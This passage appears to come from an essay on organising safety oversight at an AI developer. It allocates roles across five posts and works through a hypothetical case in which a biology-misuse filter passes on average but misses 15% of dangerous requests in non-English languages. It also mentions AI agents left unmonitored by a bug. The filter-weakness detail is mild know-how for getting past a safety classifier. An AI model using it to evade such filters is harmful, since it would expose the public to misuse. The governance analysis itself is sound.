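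A monitor who has only independence may lack the information, time and trust needed to change a decision. Suppose that an inspector first sees the biology filter in June, unaware that the engineers were worried in March about how it handled other languages. By the time the inspector finds out, the launch is two weeks away and a proper test would take longer than that. Managers who have never worked with the inspector see an obstacle and look for a way around it, so even a correct warning may change nothing.

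METR's tester at Anthropic in March 2026 was close to the work but had not designed the safeguards, and managers acted on the tester's findings. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some AI agents unmonitored. But fixing a bug takes little effort, so the case is weak evidence of whether a company would listen to the same person about a launch.

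Safety staff can also be too involved in decisions. For Woods, involvement includes helping to decide whether a system is ready and whether to allow exceptions to a standard. Under the European test for data protection officers, someone who made such decisions could not also review them. One person therefore can't easily meet all four of Woods's requirements in full, but a group might, if the members who take part in decisions answer to others who don't.

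### One release and five posts

The table applies this idea to the biology filter. It shows one possible allocation, with posts taken from the EU's code and from Charnock and colleagues. The "risk function" is the team under the chief risk officer.

| Post | Advises on | Judges | May keep confidential | Answers to | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards team | How to build the filter | Its own early tests | Who raised a doubt, but not the doubt itself | Head of research or products | The same executive |
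| Risk function | Which tests the policy requires | Whether the filter meets the policy | Who raised a doubt | Chief executive, with direct access to the board committee | Chief executive, with the committee's consent |
| Internal audit | Weak procedures, but not designs | Whether the risk function's verdict is sound, and whether the filter is on for every user | Who reported a problem | Board committee | Board committee |
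| Board committee | Nothing | Whether to launch when the others disagree | Trade secrets and security details | Full board | Full board |
| Embedded evaluator | Test methods, in recommendations it publishes | What the company tells the public | Its sources, and narrow categories of secrets | Its own organisation | Its own organisation, or the developer with the committee's consent |

The safety researcher from March is on the safeguards team and is free to suggest a second filter. The risk function is responsible for the June verdict, but it still both advises and monitors, because it has told the engineers which tests to run. Internal audit then checks the verdict. The committee sets the head of audit's pay and must approve any cut to the chief risk officer's pay, because a new supervisor offers little protection if somebody else controls the salary, as Boeing's engineers found.

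In the table, only internal audit has the job of checking that the filter is on for every user, including contractors. This is deliberate, because with five posts involved, each could otherwise assume that another had checked. Schuett mentions a related danger, that boards which receive too many uncoordinated reports suffer from "assurance fatigue" while gaps remain.

### A finding that contradicts earlier advice

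Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's policy allows the filter to miss at most 2% of the requests it should block. In April the risk function advises the engineers to test it on a sample that matches the languages of real users, 95% of whom write in English. The filter misses 1% of dangerous requests in English and 15% in other languages. Across the whole sample it misses 1.7%, so in June the risk function concludes that the filter meets the policy.

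Internal audit reviews the same results and objects to the use of the average. People who want help with a pathogen can choose which language to ask in, so the weakest result in any language matters more than the average across languages. The policy doesn't specify which figure to use. The risk function chose the average in April, so it now has a reason to defend that choice.

The risk function should explain in writing why it gave the advice, and then leave the question to others. Internal audit reports to the committee that the filter passes on one reading of the policy and fails on the other. Auditors don't make management decisions, so the committee has to choose. It could delay the launch, or allow it if the model refuses all detailed biology questions in other languages until the engineers have improved the filter. Either way, the committee records its reasons and changes the policy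 so that the next team knows which figure to use.

The embedded evaluator can read the audit report and the test results. Once the repair is finished, it publishes what happened, including that the company based its first verdict on an average. It could omit which languages were weakest if older models might still have a similar flaw, but it should report the disagreement, because readers need it to judge how well the company's checks work.

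The case also tests the table's confidentiality rules. The engineers told the researcher in March that nobody had tried other languages. If the researcher could have kept that to themselves, the risk function might have chosen its sample in April without knowing about the gap. Under these rules, the researcher withholds the engineers' names but adds "not tested outside English" to a list that the risk function and the auditors can read. On a team of four, withholding names won't do much to hide who spoke. But the list treats an untested area like any other unfinished task, which should make it easier for engineers to mention one.

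The chief risk officer should not lose pay over the April advice if it was honest and reasonable at the time. Otherwise risk staff will learn to give vague advice, or none until June. The committee can treat hidden evidence differently, and it can also consider whether the same mistake keeps happening.

The allocation would work less well if the committee had approved the sampling plan in April. Internal audit would then have to tell the people who set its pay that they had been wrong, and the committee would be reviewing its own decision. For this reason, the committee does not advise on anything. If it did advise on the plan, only the embedded evaluator would have no stake in it, and the developer could still end the evaluator's access with the committee's consent. A regulator would be in a better position to judge.

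### Signs that the arrangement is failing

A developer could follow the table exactly and still have monitors who change nothing. One warning sign is that serious findings tend to come after launches. The company can measure the delay by recording the date of each finding and the date someone at the company first knew of the problem. If engineers knew of a problem in March and the auditors heard about it in July, either the auditors didn't ask about it or the engineers didn't trust them enough to tell them.

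Findings may also become milder as they pass up the hierarchy, as David Beim found at the New York Fed. The committee could ask for the first drafts of a few reports each year and compare them with the versions it received. Some changes will correct mistakes, but if nearly every change makes the company look better, the committee should talk to the people who wrote the drafts.

If internal audit never disagrees with the risk function in two or three audits, the risk function may just be good at its job, but twenty audits without a disagreement are suspicious. The company could test whether faults get caught by planting a harmless one and seeing how long it takes anyone to report it. For example, it could turn off a filter's alerts for a small group of test accounts that only staff can use. The auditors would know that such tests happen but not when.

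Charnock and colleagues mention that employees may censor themselves around embedded evaluators, or move sensitive discussions to places where the evaluators can't read them. It would be a fairly clear example if staff stopped posting in a safety channel the week an evaluator joined. A developer shouldn't read its employees' private messages to check, because that would make them more guarded. It could instead use the anonymous survey suggested in the EU's code to ask separately whether staff would report a failed test to the risk function, the auditors and the evaluator. Low scores for all three would suggest that staff fear the consequences of any report, while a low score for only one would point to a problem with that role.

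The company should also track exceptions. The committee may reasonably let one model launch with a temporary restriction in place of a working filter, but if it renews the same exception for the next three models, the restriction has become the policy without anyone judging whether it is good enough.
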